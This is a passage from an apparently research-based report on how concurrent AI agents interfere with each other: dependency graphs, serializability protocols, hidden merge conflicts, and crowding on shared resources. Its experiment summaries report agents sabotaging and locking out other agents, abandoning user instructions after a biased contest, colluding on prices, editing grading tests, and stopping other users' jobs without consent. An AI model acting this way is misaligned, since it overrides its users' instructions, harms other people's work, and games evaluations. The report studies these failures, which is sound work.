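Once somebody has listed the hyperedges, or joint requirements, a program can quickly compute everything that a set of agents can reach. Joint requirements are common in ordinary work, and Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 records of tasks that used several tools. Most are harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, but somebody still has to think of the dangerous ones.

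The permission graph misses little but is too dense to use. The footprint graph is usable, but it proves nothing about accesses and effects that nobody declared. Wang and colleagues faced a similar choice with IFTTT, where removing false connections also removed some real ones.

### Retaliation, negotiation, collusion and identical choices

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives. Rules have no incentives, so most interference between them resembles miscoordination. Agents can also respond to each other in ways that a footprint doesn't record.

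After the cost agent deletes several of its servers, the reliability agent might lock every new server against deletion or remove the cost agent's access. Somebody could write a rule that did the same, but anyone reading the rule would see the retaliation. For the agents, the footprint graph shows only that both change servers.

Collusion is harder to detect because it depends on what agents would do in circumstances that may never arise. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies agents that set prices. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81. In a cartel, if one cut its price to 1.63, the other would retaliate with cuts that made this unprofitable. If neither ever cuts its price, the record is the same whether or not the other would retaliate. The footprints are also the same, since in both cases each agent reads the other's price and writes its own.

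Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare what the other agent does in the copy and in the original. They keep the random choices the same in both as far as they can. A response alone doesn't prove collusion, because even a seller that maximizes only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a cut.

Agents can sometimes resolve a conflict by negotiating. The cost and reliability agents, for example, might agree to keep two spare servers by day and none at night. But agents can also agree to break a rule, as some of Cahyono's pairs did. Checking the agents' separate instructions wouldn't reveal either kind of agreement.

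Copies of one model can also act together without any agreement. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies a quiz, put some of the answers in each copy's private notes, and forbade the copies to share them. The copies could use a wiki that had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title. Copies of the same model often chose the same title, such as the wording of the question. The behaviour of pairs predicted how much groups of up to 16 copies shared, but in larger groups most models shared more than predicted, because copies also responded to what many others had written.

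An irrelevant detail in a shared prompt can coordinate agents. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to choose separately whether to participate, aiming for one-third participation. Some models treated a long identifier in the prompt as a number and participated if it was in the lowest third of its range. This works for one agent, but four agents that apply it to the same identifier will all make the same choice. If the agents chose independently, about 21% of groups would be unanimous ((1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴). With a shared identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous for two of the models. Every agent read the identifier but none wrote it, so the footprint test would find no conflict.

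*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives a formula for how such agreement can overload a shared resource. If N agents each request one unit with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If each of 20 agents requests one unit with probability p = 1/2, the average demand is 10 units whatever the correlation between their choices. The variance is 5 if the agents choose independently and 52.5 if the correlation between each pair is ρ = 0.5. If they always choose alike, all 20 request a unit half the time, compared with about once in a million times if they choose independently.

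Identical rules act alike, and an analyst can see that they are identical and which inputs they share. Predicting which input will lead AI agents to act alike is harder. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), adding a warning to a daily broadcast made simulated commuters built from one model crowd onto one road, even though some would have gained by switching roads.

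### Noticing and repairing a clash

A rule can't tell whether another rule has spoiled its work, but an agent may be able to judge whether a change matters and repair the damage. Databases usually handle conflicts by making one task wait or restart. Lyu and colleagues argue that both methods waste a lot of time or work for agents, which may work for hours and tend to read far more than they need. They propose telling an agent what has changed and letting it decide what to do.

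An agent often doesn't need to do anything when another agent changes something it has read. If the other agent adds a line to a log file, for example, the first agent's plan is probably unaffected. The change does matter if one agent is building a trial copy of a service while another replaces a faulty version of the original. Once told of the replacement, the first agent only has to change the version in its copy and can keep the rest of its work.

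Lyu and colleagues prove that the outcome under their protocol is serializable, meaning it matches what the agents would have produced if they had run one after another. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed alone, uses only tools with declared footprints, and correctly judges each change it hears about. Rule analysis needs no assumption like the last one, which failed in about 5% of trials in their tests.

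Repairs can also cause a loop. Suppose one agent has to set x to half of y, another has to set y to half of x, and both values start at 8. The first sets x to 4. The second learns of this and sets y to 2, so the first corrects x to 1, and they continue indefinitely. If they had run one after the other, they would have stopped at x = 4 and y = 2. Footprints do reveal this danger, because each agent reads what the other writes. Lyu and colleagues prevent the loop by ordering the agents at the start and telling each one only about changes made by agents ahead of it.

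An agent can return a group of servers to its earlier size, but it can't take back an email or a payment. For actions that can't be undone, Lyu and colleagues give up the speed of working in parallel and make the agent wait until every agent ahead of it has finished.

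## Experiments on agents that do not know of each other

Two agents can each do their jobs correctly on the same system and still leave it in a wrong state. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of servers. Each program runs from an image, a packaged copy of its code, and a record called a deployment specifies which image to use and how many copies of the program to run.

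### A repair and a copy on one cluster

A faulty update had left three services, named geo, profile and reservation, on a bad image. Agent A's task was to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B's task was to prepare a canary for geo, meaning a trial deployment that takes a small share of live traffic before a wider release. B had to copy geo's current image into a new deployment and leave it with no running copies until the release. Neither agent knew about the other, and their steps interleaved like this:

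1. A lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image.
2. B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
3. B creates the canary with that image.
4. A restores the correct image on geo, profile and reservation.

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident, so the canary kept the bad image. It had no running copies, so no alarm went off. The fault would have appeared only when the release sent live traffic to the canary.

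If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the correct image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the other three. The canary ends up with the correct image in both cases but did not in the actual run, so the result matches neither order and the run was not serializable.

A common precaution is to keep agents from changing the same thing. Lyu and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, prompts teams of agents to work on separate files. That would not have helped here, because A changed only existing deployments, B only created a new one, and the two interfered through what they read.

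### Dependencies and the precedence graph

Database researchers have a standard test for runs like this one. They call a group of reads and writes that belong together a transaction, and here each agent's whole task counts as one. Two transactions can depend on each other in three ways:

- **Write then read.** One transaction reads a value that the other wrote, so the writer comes first.
- **Write then write.** Both write the same item, so the one that wrote earlier comes first.
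- **Read then write.** One transaction reads a value that the other later replaces. The reader comes first, because it didn't see the change.

The precedence graph has a point for each transaction and, for each conflict between two transactions, an arrow from the one that acted first to the other. It shows what happened in one run, whereas a triggering graph for rules shows what could happen. If the graph has no cycle, the transactions can be put in an order that fits every arrow, and running them one at a time in that order would have given the same result. If it has a cycle, no such order exists. The run might still end in a state that some serial order would have produced, for example because a later write erased the difference, but this is not guaranteed.

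In the cluster, B read geo's image before A replaced it, so B comes before A. But A listed the deployments before B added the canary, so A also comes before B, which makes a cycle. The second ordering is easy to miss because A never read the canary, but only ran a search that would have matched it had it existed. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues call this a phantom in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (1995).

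*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) gives a simpler example of the same pattern. Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and at least one has to stay on. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call and then take one off call. If the transactions run one after the other, the second finds only one doctor on call and stops, but if they run at the same time, both find two. One then removes Alice and the other removes Bob, leaving nobody on call. A check for overlapping writes doesn't detect the conflict because the transactions change different rows of the table.

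Ports and Grittner also describe a fault that needs three transactions. A business groups its receipts into daily batches. The first transaction looks up the current batch number and later files a receipt under it. In between, a second transaction closes the day by increasing the batch number, and a third adds up the batch that has just closed. The total then omits a receipt from that batch. Any two of these transactions, run with the same timing, would match some serial order, but the three together match none, even though the third only reads data. Testing pairs would miss this fault, but following the arrows would find it because they form a cycle in which the receipt comes before the closing, the closing before the total, and the total before the receipt.

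Engineers can sometimes run this test in advance. When an application uses a fixed set of database programs, they can graph every dependency that could arise between the programs, as *Robustness against Read Committed for Transaction Templates* (2021) explains. If certain kinds of cycle are absent from the graph, no run of those programs can go wrong, even on the database's faster, less strict settings. This closely resembles the analysis of smart-home rules.

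Analyzing how programs interact works less well when nobody knows the programs in advance. Ports and Grittner describe the Wisconsin court system, where more than 20 full-time programmers kept writing new queries for a database with hundreds of tables. Keeping an analysis of all their interactions up to date was not feasible, and no analysis could cover a query that an administrator might type by hand to repair data. The courts needed a database that checked for dangerous patterns while it ran. An AI agent is more like the administrator than like a fixed program, since it decides what to read and change as it goes.

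### Why locks and restarts suit agents badly

Databases usually enforce serializability in one of two ways. Under two-phase locking, a transaction locks each item before using it and keeps the lock until it finishes. Several transactions can read an item at once, but a transaction must wait to change an item until no other is using it. Under optimistic control, transactions take no locks and keep their changes in a private buffer. Before publishing the changes, the database checks whether another transaction has altered what this one read. If so, it discards the work and restarts the transaction.

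Both methods suit transactions that last milliseconds. Agents run far longer and read a wider range of data, so they lose much more time waiting for locks and more work when they restart.

A change to a live cluster can't wait in a buffer, because the command has to take effect before the agent can see whether it worked. Locking is also a problem on live systems when two agents each wait for the other, because one of them has to start again after making changes that the system may be unable to reverse.

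Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each method, supplying the undo operations that locking would otherwise lack:

| Method | Time | Canary's image | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | correct | B works alone, after or before A |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad | neither notices a problem |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct | each waits for the other, then B restarts |
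| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | correct | B loses about 32 s of work |
| Lyu and colleagues' protocol | 32.8 s | correct | B changes one setting |

Under locking, each agent had read something that the other needed to change, so both stopped. Under optimistic concurrency control, B had begun by looking over the whole cluster, and all three of A's repairs changed something B had read. B could not tell which of these changes mattered, so it redid everything.

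### An order fixed at launch

The protocol in the last row ranks the agents at the start and notifies each one only about changes made by agents ahead of it. CoAgent, the software that implements the protocol, sits between the agents and the cluster and handles each tool call.

When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns a value that includes changes by higher-ranked agents and leaves out changes by lower-ranked ones. To do this, it can save a copy of a file, or of something like a list of running programs, after each change. If it can't save copies, it temporarily undoes the lower-ranked agents' changes, lets the read go ahead and notifies those agents.

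Writes can also arrive in the wrong order. If a lower-ranked agent has already changed an item when a higher-ranked one gets to it, CoAgent undoes that change, applies the higher-ranked agent's change, and then reapplies the lower-ranked agent's. If the lower-ranked agent overwrote the old value, CoAgent only records the late change, because the overwrite would have erased it anyway.

All this depends on being able to undo actions, and some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. For example, nobody can rebuild a deleted database from the command that deleted it. Each tool that makes reversible changes therefore has three parts, written before any conflict arises. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state.

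In the canary case, A ranked ahead of B, so CoAgent notified B when A repaired geo. B reread geo's image and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change.

For a broader test, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-maintenance tasks from existing benchmarks. The tasks in those benchmarks never competed with one another, so the researchers wrote a conflicting task for each of the ten. They ran each pair ten times under each method and counted a run as correct if its final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

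Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. Locking raised this sharply, but it averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. Optimistic control was slower than serial runs, at 0.93 times the speed, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The protocol came within 5% of the correctness of serial runs at 1.4 times the speed, using 1.15 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination were only about 1.5 times as fast as serial ones, so the protocol achieved most of the possible speedup.

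The remaining errors occurred in five of the hundred runs, when agents misjudged notices. The agents used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, though they didn't test this.

The protocol's guarantee also depends on each agent being able to succeed alone, in every serial order. Suppose again that a reliability agent adds a spare server and a cost agent then deletes it. The same thing would happen if the two ran one after the other, so the run is serializable and the protocol would allow it. Lyu and colleagues would class the problem as a fault in the tasks. Serializability prevents errors caused by timing, but it can't resolve a conflict between two agents' goals.

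The guarantee also requires agents to use only tools with declared footprints, which rules out the ordinary command line that many agents rely on. CoAgent therefore adds a second kind of agent that may read the system but not change it. This agent builds tools on request, labels what each one reads and writes, and supplies the undo operation. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks. Agents using these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while agents with a plain command line solved 45. The tools helped partly because the list of them suggested what to look for.

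This makes the protocol much more practical, but a language model now supplies the footprints, and a label that omits something could break the guarantee. The 71 tasks ran one after another, so they didn't test whether the labels were complete enough to prevent clashes.

### Code that works alone and fails when combined

In software development, each agent usually works on its own copy of the code, and a program such as Git merges the copies afterwards. Git reports a textual conflict when two agents have changed the same lines in different ways. It can't check whether changes to different lines will work together.

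*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores recently used prices, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if a bulk update lowers a cached price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100. The first agent's change created a requirement that every update clear the cache, and the second agent couldn't have read about it because it wasn't in the original code.

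To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two combined. If F₁ and F₂ are the tests that fail with each change alone, and F₁₂ the tests that fail with both, the interference is the number of tests that fail only in combination:

Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|

They then deliberately created conflicts in Django, using 12 of its existing helper functions. In one case, a script renamed the function phone2numeric, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote a new function to remove spaces and hyphens from a number and then convert it. The agent called phone2numeric by its old name, so its code worked alone but crashed after the merge. Other scripts added a required argument to a function or changed the type of value it returned. They tested each function with all three kinds of change, three times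 each, for a total of 108 runs. In 105 of them, the agent's code worked alone and merged cleanly but failed after the merge.

The agents did much better when they received a message describing the finished change, succeeding in 89 of 108 runs. Some runs failed because the agent edited the helper function itself, which caused a textual conflict.

In a separate test, the script changed between one and four of four invented helper functions. Without a message, the agents' code failed an average of 2.50 times, which is the average of one, two, three and four, because it generally failed once for each changed function. With a message of about 130 tokens, the average fell to 0.04. The message was complete and accurate because the researchers generated it from the script. Agents working at the same time could usually send only a plan or an unfinished draft, and Xia and colleagues haven't tested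 how well that would work.

### Whether it helps to know about the other agent

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of task pair. In a contradictory pair, both tasks require changes to the same code, and the obvious solutions are incompatible. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants an option to sort it in reverse. A single line of code can do both, but two agents may each replace that line with their own version. In a complementary pair, the agents work on different parts that must fit together, such as a function and the code that calls it.

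The percentages below are the shares of pairs in which the final code satisfied both developers. All the agents ran Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |

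The gains from telling the agents about each other were too small to be statistically significant. Six other combinations of model and software showed the same large drop when agents unaware of each other worked on contradictory pairs at the same time.

Better work by each agent would not close the gap. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents debug against the tests for their own tasks, a single agent given both tasks succeeded on 98% of the contradictory pairs, but two agents unaware of each other succeeded on only 38%.

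The two kinds of pair also tended to fail differently. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests, and nearly all of these cases produced a textual conflict that Git would report. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the code merged cleanly but then broke because the agents had chosen different names, arguments or data formats. Those failures are harder to notice and closely resemble the ones Xia and colleagues planted.

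*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents are problems of timing. The success of agents that took turns seems to support this, but the second agent could also see the first one's finished code. When Mediratta and colleagues gave agents working simultaneously each other's full instructions and a way to exchange messages, the agents succeeded on 56% of contradictory pairs and 83% of complementary ones. So what the unaware agents didn't know held them back at least as much as working at the same time did.

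### How often clashes occur when nobody plants them

All these success rates come from tasks that researchers designed or selected to clash. Mediratta and colleagues, for instance, kept a contradictory pair only if a correct solution to one task could not be merged with a correct solution to the other. An 84% failure rate on such pairs shows that agents handle clashes badly, but it doesn't measure how often clashes occur.

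Xia and colleagues also looked for clashes that nobody had planted. They started with 685 proposed changes (pull requests) that the Django project had reviewed and accepted, and found 417 pairs that touched a common file and could be tested from the same starting point. AI agents then redid both tasks in each pair separately. In 834 runs, one pair of changes interfered, causing a single test to fail. When GPT-5.5 attempted the most strongly coupled pairs, none of its 72 runs showed interference.

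Their first count had been much higher because of two mistakes in grading. Some agents had edited the test files, so the tests didn't always run in the same form. The researchers had also tested each change alone only on its own task's tests, but tested the combined changes on both sets. If the second agent's change broke one of the first task's tests by itself, the failure would first appear after the merge and look like interference. Once Xia and colleagues discarded the agents' edits to the tests and ran every test in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

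The corrected figure is probably too low for ordinary parallel work. The original developers may have adjusted their changes to fit together before the project accepted them, which would leave tasks that no longer clash. Xia and colleagues also excluded pairs whose original changes conflicted textually, and these made up about 36% of the candidates in one batch.

Records from human programmers suggest that hidden conflicts are not so rare before anyone repairs them. *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of repeating merges that developers had made in three open-source projects. About 16% of the merges had textual conflicts. Another 1% merged cleanly but failed to build into a working program, and 6% built but failed their tests. The merging software did not detect these last two kinds, which made up about a third of all the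 conflicts.

*AgenticFlict* (2026) found textual conflicts in 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests from AI agents, but didn't look for hidden conflicts. Xia and colleagues say that measuring how often hidden conflicts occur naturally would require records of agents' parallel work as it was before review or repair.

Even then, the rate would depend heavily on the kind of work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reports an experiment in which agents acted on stale reads in 1% of sessions on one workload, 35% on another and 100% on a third. The author designed the first and third workloads to produce extreme results.

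### Checking pairs by what they change

The simplest pairwise check for agents compares what each one plans to change. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of coding tasks, half of which a benchmark had labelled as conflicting. A language model first declared which parts of the code each task would change. An ordinary program then compared the two declarations and, if they overlapped, made the agents take turns.

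With this check, the share of runs in which both tasks succeeded rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, the same as when the agents always took turns. But the check prevented clashes mainly by making the agents take turns, which it did in 96.7% of runs, including 42 of the 45 runs on pairs labelled as safe.

Nikolaev also tried a more selective version, which initially reserved only the changes that the declaration marked as definite and blocked any change that the declaration didn't cover. It made agents take turns in only 6 of the 45 safe runs, but it blocked 46 of all 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code outside its declaration. In 45 of those 46 runs, the declaration included the right file but not the right lines. The broad declarations were reliable but of little use for finding safe pairs, and the narrow ones often left out code that the agents turned out to need.

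Even comparing the files that agents actually changed can miss conflicts between them. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examined 715 pairs of agents' pull requests, 167 of which conflicted textually. In 79 of the 167 (47.3%), the two pull requests changed none of the same files. This happens because a pull request lists only the changes since its own starting point, while Git compares everything that has changed since the two branches last matched. The sample over-represented pairs from different makers' agents, so the percentage doesn't apply to pull requests in general.

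Subramanian and colleagues point out that there is little need to predict textual conflicts when Git can attempt the merge, which typically took 0.02 seconds. At that speed, trying every pair among 100 pull requests would take under two minutes. But a trial merge would not have found the renamed phone function or the stale price, and it can't be used on a live cluster, which has no separate copies to merge.

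Finding those clashes requires knowing what each agent relied on as well as what it changed. Much of that is hard to observe, as Khan found when logging agents' web requests. For code, the alternative is to run the tests on every combined pair of changes, which takes longer than a merge and finds only failures that someone has written a test for.

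## Experiments on agents that react to each other

Neither agent in the Kubernetes run learned that the other was active. Agents that notice each other can change their plans in response, which fixed rules can't do. Several experiments from 2026 measured the effects.

### Three migrations of one backend

In the main experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model worked on the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), which was written in Python. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, and at first no copy had information about the others. The setting resembled something Anthropic had seen in real use. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models.

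With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions, sabotaged the others' and grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent shut the others out of the system.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
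- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the truce came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. On a real system, the other users would have lost their access in the meantime. In many truces, the agents cleaned up, apologised in writing, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent with the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions,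 though no user had agreed to a contest.

Three rules could start the same conflict if each converted the backend to its own language whenever it was in any other. A tool like HomeGuard would find a loop between each pair of rules. An analyst could find the agents' conflict just as easily from their instructions, since all three change the same program in incompatible ways. Running the agents one at a time would not resolve the conflict, because each would replace the previous agent's work.

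The three rules would keep converting the backend forever, but they would do nothing else. The agents also interfered with each other's access to the system, which no instruction mentioned. A footprint based on their tasks would include the backend but leave out the things they fought over. A graph of their permissions would include those things, since the agents had administrator rights, but it would show only that each agent could interfere with almost anything. Neither graph could predict how an episode would end, because that depended on the model, even with the same kind of instructions and permissions. Tighter permissions would probably have limited the damage, because an agent that can replace a backend but can't manage accounts has fewer ways to shut anyone out.

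Newer models also clashed less in ordinary shared work, partly by working in separate files. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in one repository over 12 hours. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned most of the pull requests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but a typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its changes. Working in separate files avoids textual conflicts but doesn't prevent faults like the stale price.

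### When every agent makes the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch, a separate line of work in the repository, the same name. Two agents are enough to cause that kind of collision, so a test with pairs of agents could reveal it. Another of Anthropic's experiments went wrong in a way that only a larger group could produce. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

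This resembles the three appliances that trip a breaker although any two can run safely. An engineer can add up the appliances' power ratings in advance. But the agents chose their own rate of requests, so an analyst would have had to predict that all of them would send requests this fast.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured this effect under controlled conditions. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. In each round, server A could take six jobs and server B two. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents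 mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main test, server A had failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go. The agents received a record showing that A had just completed a job, so they could infer that it was working. At most eight jobs could be completed, six on A and two on B. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, completed about six jobs and left B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed an average of 4.88 jobs.

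Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The last two rows used the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol chose A about equally often in both (160 and 158 of 216 decisions). Testing agents one at a time would therefore have shown no difference between the two arrangements, even though one completed two more jobs. The remedy doesn't work for every model, since Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A regardless of the numbers.

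Crowding doesn't always cost anything. With n jobs, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the number of jobs lost when every agent chooses A is:

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

This is 8 − 6 = 2 with nine jobs and one round, and zero with six jobs or with a second round. Haiku's results matched the formula in all four settings that Ezaki and colleagues tried. So once somebody has measured how a model behaves, simple arithmetic can predict when that behaviour will overload a shared resource.

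Similar behaviour can affect prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Agents given a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

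Anthropic describes both cases as collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Competing sellers with identical costs would also end up charging the same price, though a lower one, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. Tran and Yu forced one seller to cut its price to see whether the others would retaliate, but Anthropic doesn't describe a test like this.

Similarity helps when the agents need to agree. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. When several robots wanted the same goal, each asked its own copy of a language model which robot should have it, without consulting the others. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A fixed rule that favours the lower-numbered robot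 gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If both copies give G to robot 2, robot 1 goes to H and both robots finish within 5 steps.

In 8,511 such conflicts, the copies agreed on the first attempt between 60.6% and 99.0% of the time, depending on which of seven small models they ran. With every model, the robots finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under the fixed rule. But each copy was told in its prompt that the others were identical to it, and all the robots shared one payoff. Agents that work for different people usually can't count on having identical counterparts or a shared payoff.

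*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) explains both the idle server and the robots. Two agents that tend to give the same answers can easily settle on one choice, but they can make different choices without communicating only if they differ from each other or can randomise reliably.

### Coordination through a shared store

Agents can also use each other's work without knowing that other agents are there. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes. The prompt described this place as part of the agent's own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. For example, one had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and the other the digits of 659838 (39). Each then had to report the product of the two sums,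 1,326, without being given the other's number.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store instead, no run in either version ended with both agents giving the right answer.

The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. Those running Astra saved their half in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, as they would if they were keeping notes for themselves. Information passed between agents because each saved its result and later checked the store again. The later check depended on a phrase in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment.

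Models differed mainly in whether their agents saved anything. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's agents saved their half in 9 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash's in none of 100. In the second researcher's version, the figures were 16 of 50 and 10 of 49. But across all the models, when an agent listed the store's contents and found another agent's entry, it then read from the store in 493 of 501 runs.

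This is an ordinary overlap of footprints, and an analyst who knew that the agents shared the store would draw an arrow between them. Whether one agent actually affects the other depends on the model and on a few words in the prompt about checking one's work. A test of the two agents run before those words were added could easily miss the chain.

Small choices in the experiment also affected the counts. In a version with new wording, GPT-5 nano seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs. In most of these, an agent returned to its own note and found that another agent had overwritten it by saving a note with the same name. That is closer to an action conflict than to coordination. A stricter count left only 2 of the 17 runs.

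### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways for several people to use a shared resource through AI, either with one agent per user or with a single coordinator serving everyone. It covered 77 scenarios across four settings. In the first, researchers' agents shared a budget of AI tokens too small for all their jobs. In the second, developers' agents competed to merge their changes before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking. The table gives scores for three of the settings, with teams whose agents could exchange messages. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the last is the share of urgent patients booked in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

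| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

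The causes varied. Under the token budget, many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Low scores were most strongly associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value raised the Claude teams' scores above the coordinator's in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of 16.

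Some models interfered deliberately. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. A checker based only on the total score would therefore accept the takeovers, even if they harmed the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

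At the clinic, messages didn't reliably help. In the episodes run both with and without a messaging channel, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without it and 69.5% with it, although teams without it could still leave notes on patients' records. When information about a patient arrived in pieces, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. The agents often offered a later date or another alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to book the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' scores to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both scores are higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't get these instructions.

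The failed group orders often involved something close to a stale read, where an agent acts on out-of-date information. The user's request reached the ordering agent in at least 94% of the team episodes with an order, but it was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%, and was otherwise still waiting. Agents with the request in context honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the others.

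Paliskara and colleagues then had the software block an order until the agent had read its messages, and reran the episodes that had failed. With the block, 73.1% of these episodes succeeded with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Without the block, 45.5% and 30.3% succeeded when rerun, so the block accounts for only part of the improvement. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the token budget.

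### Problems that nobody checks for

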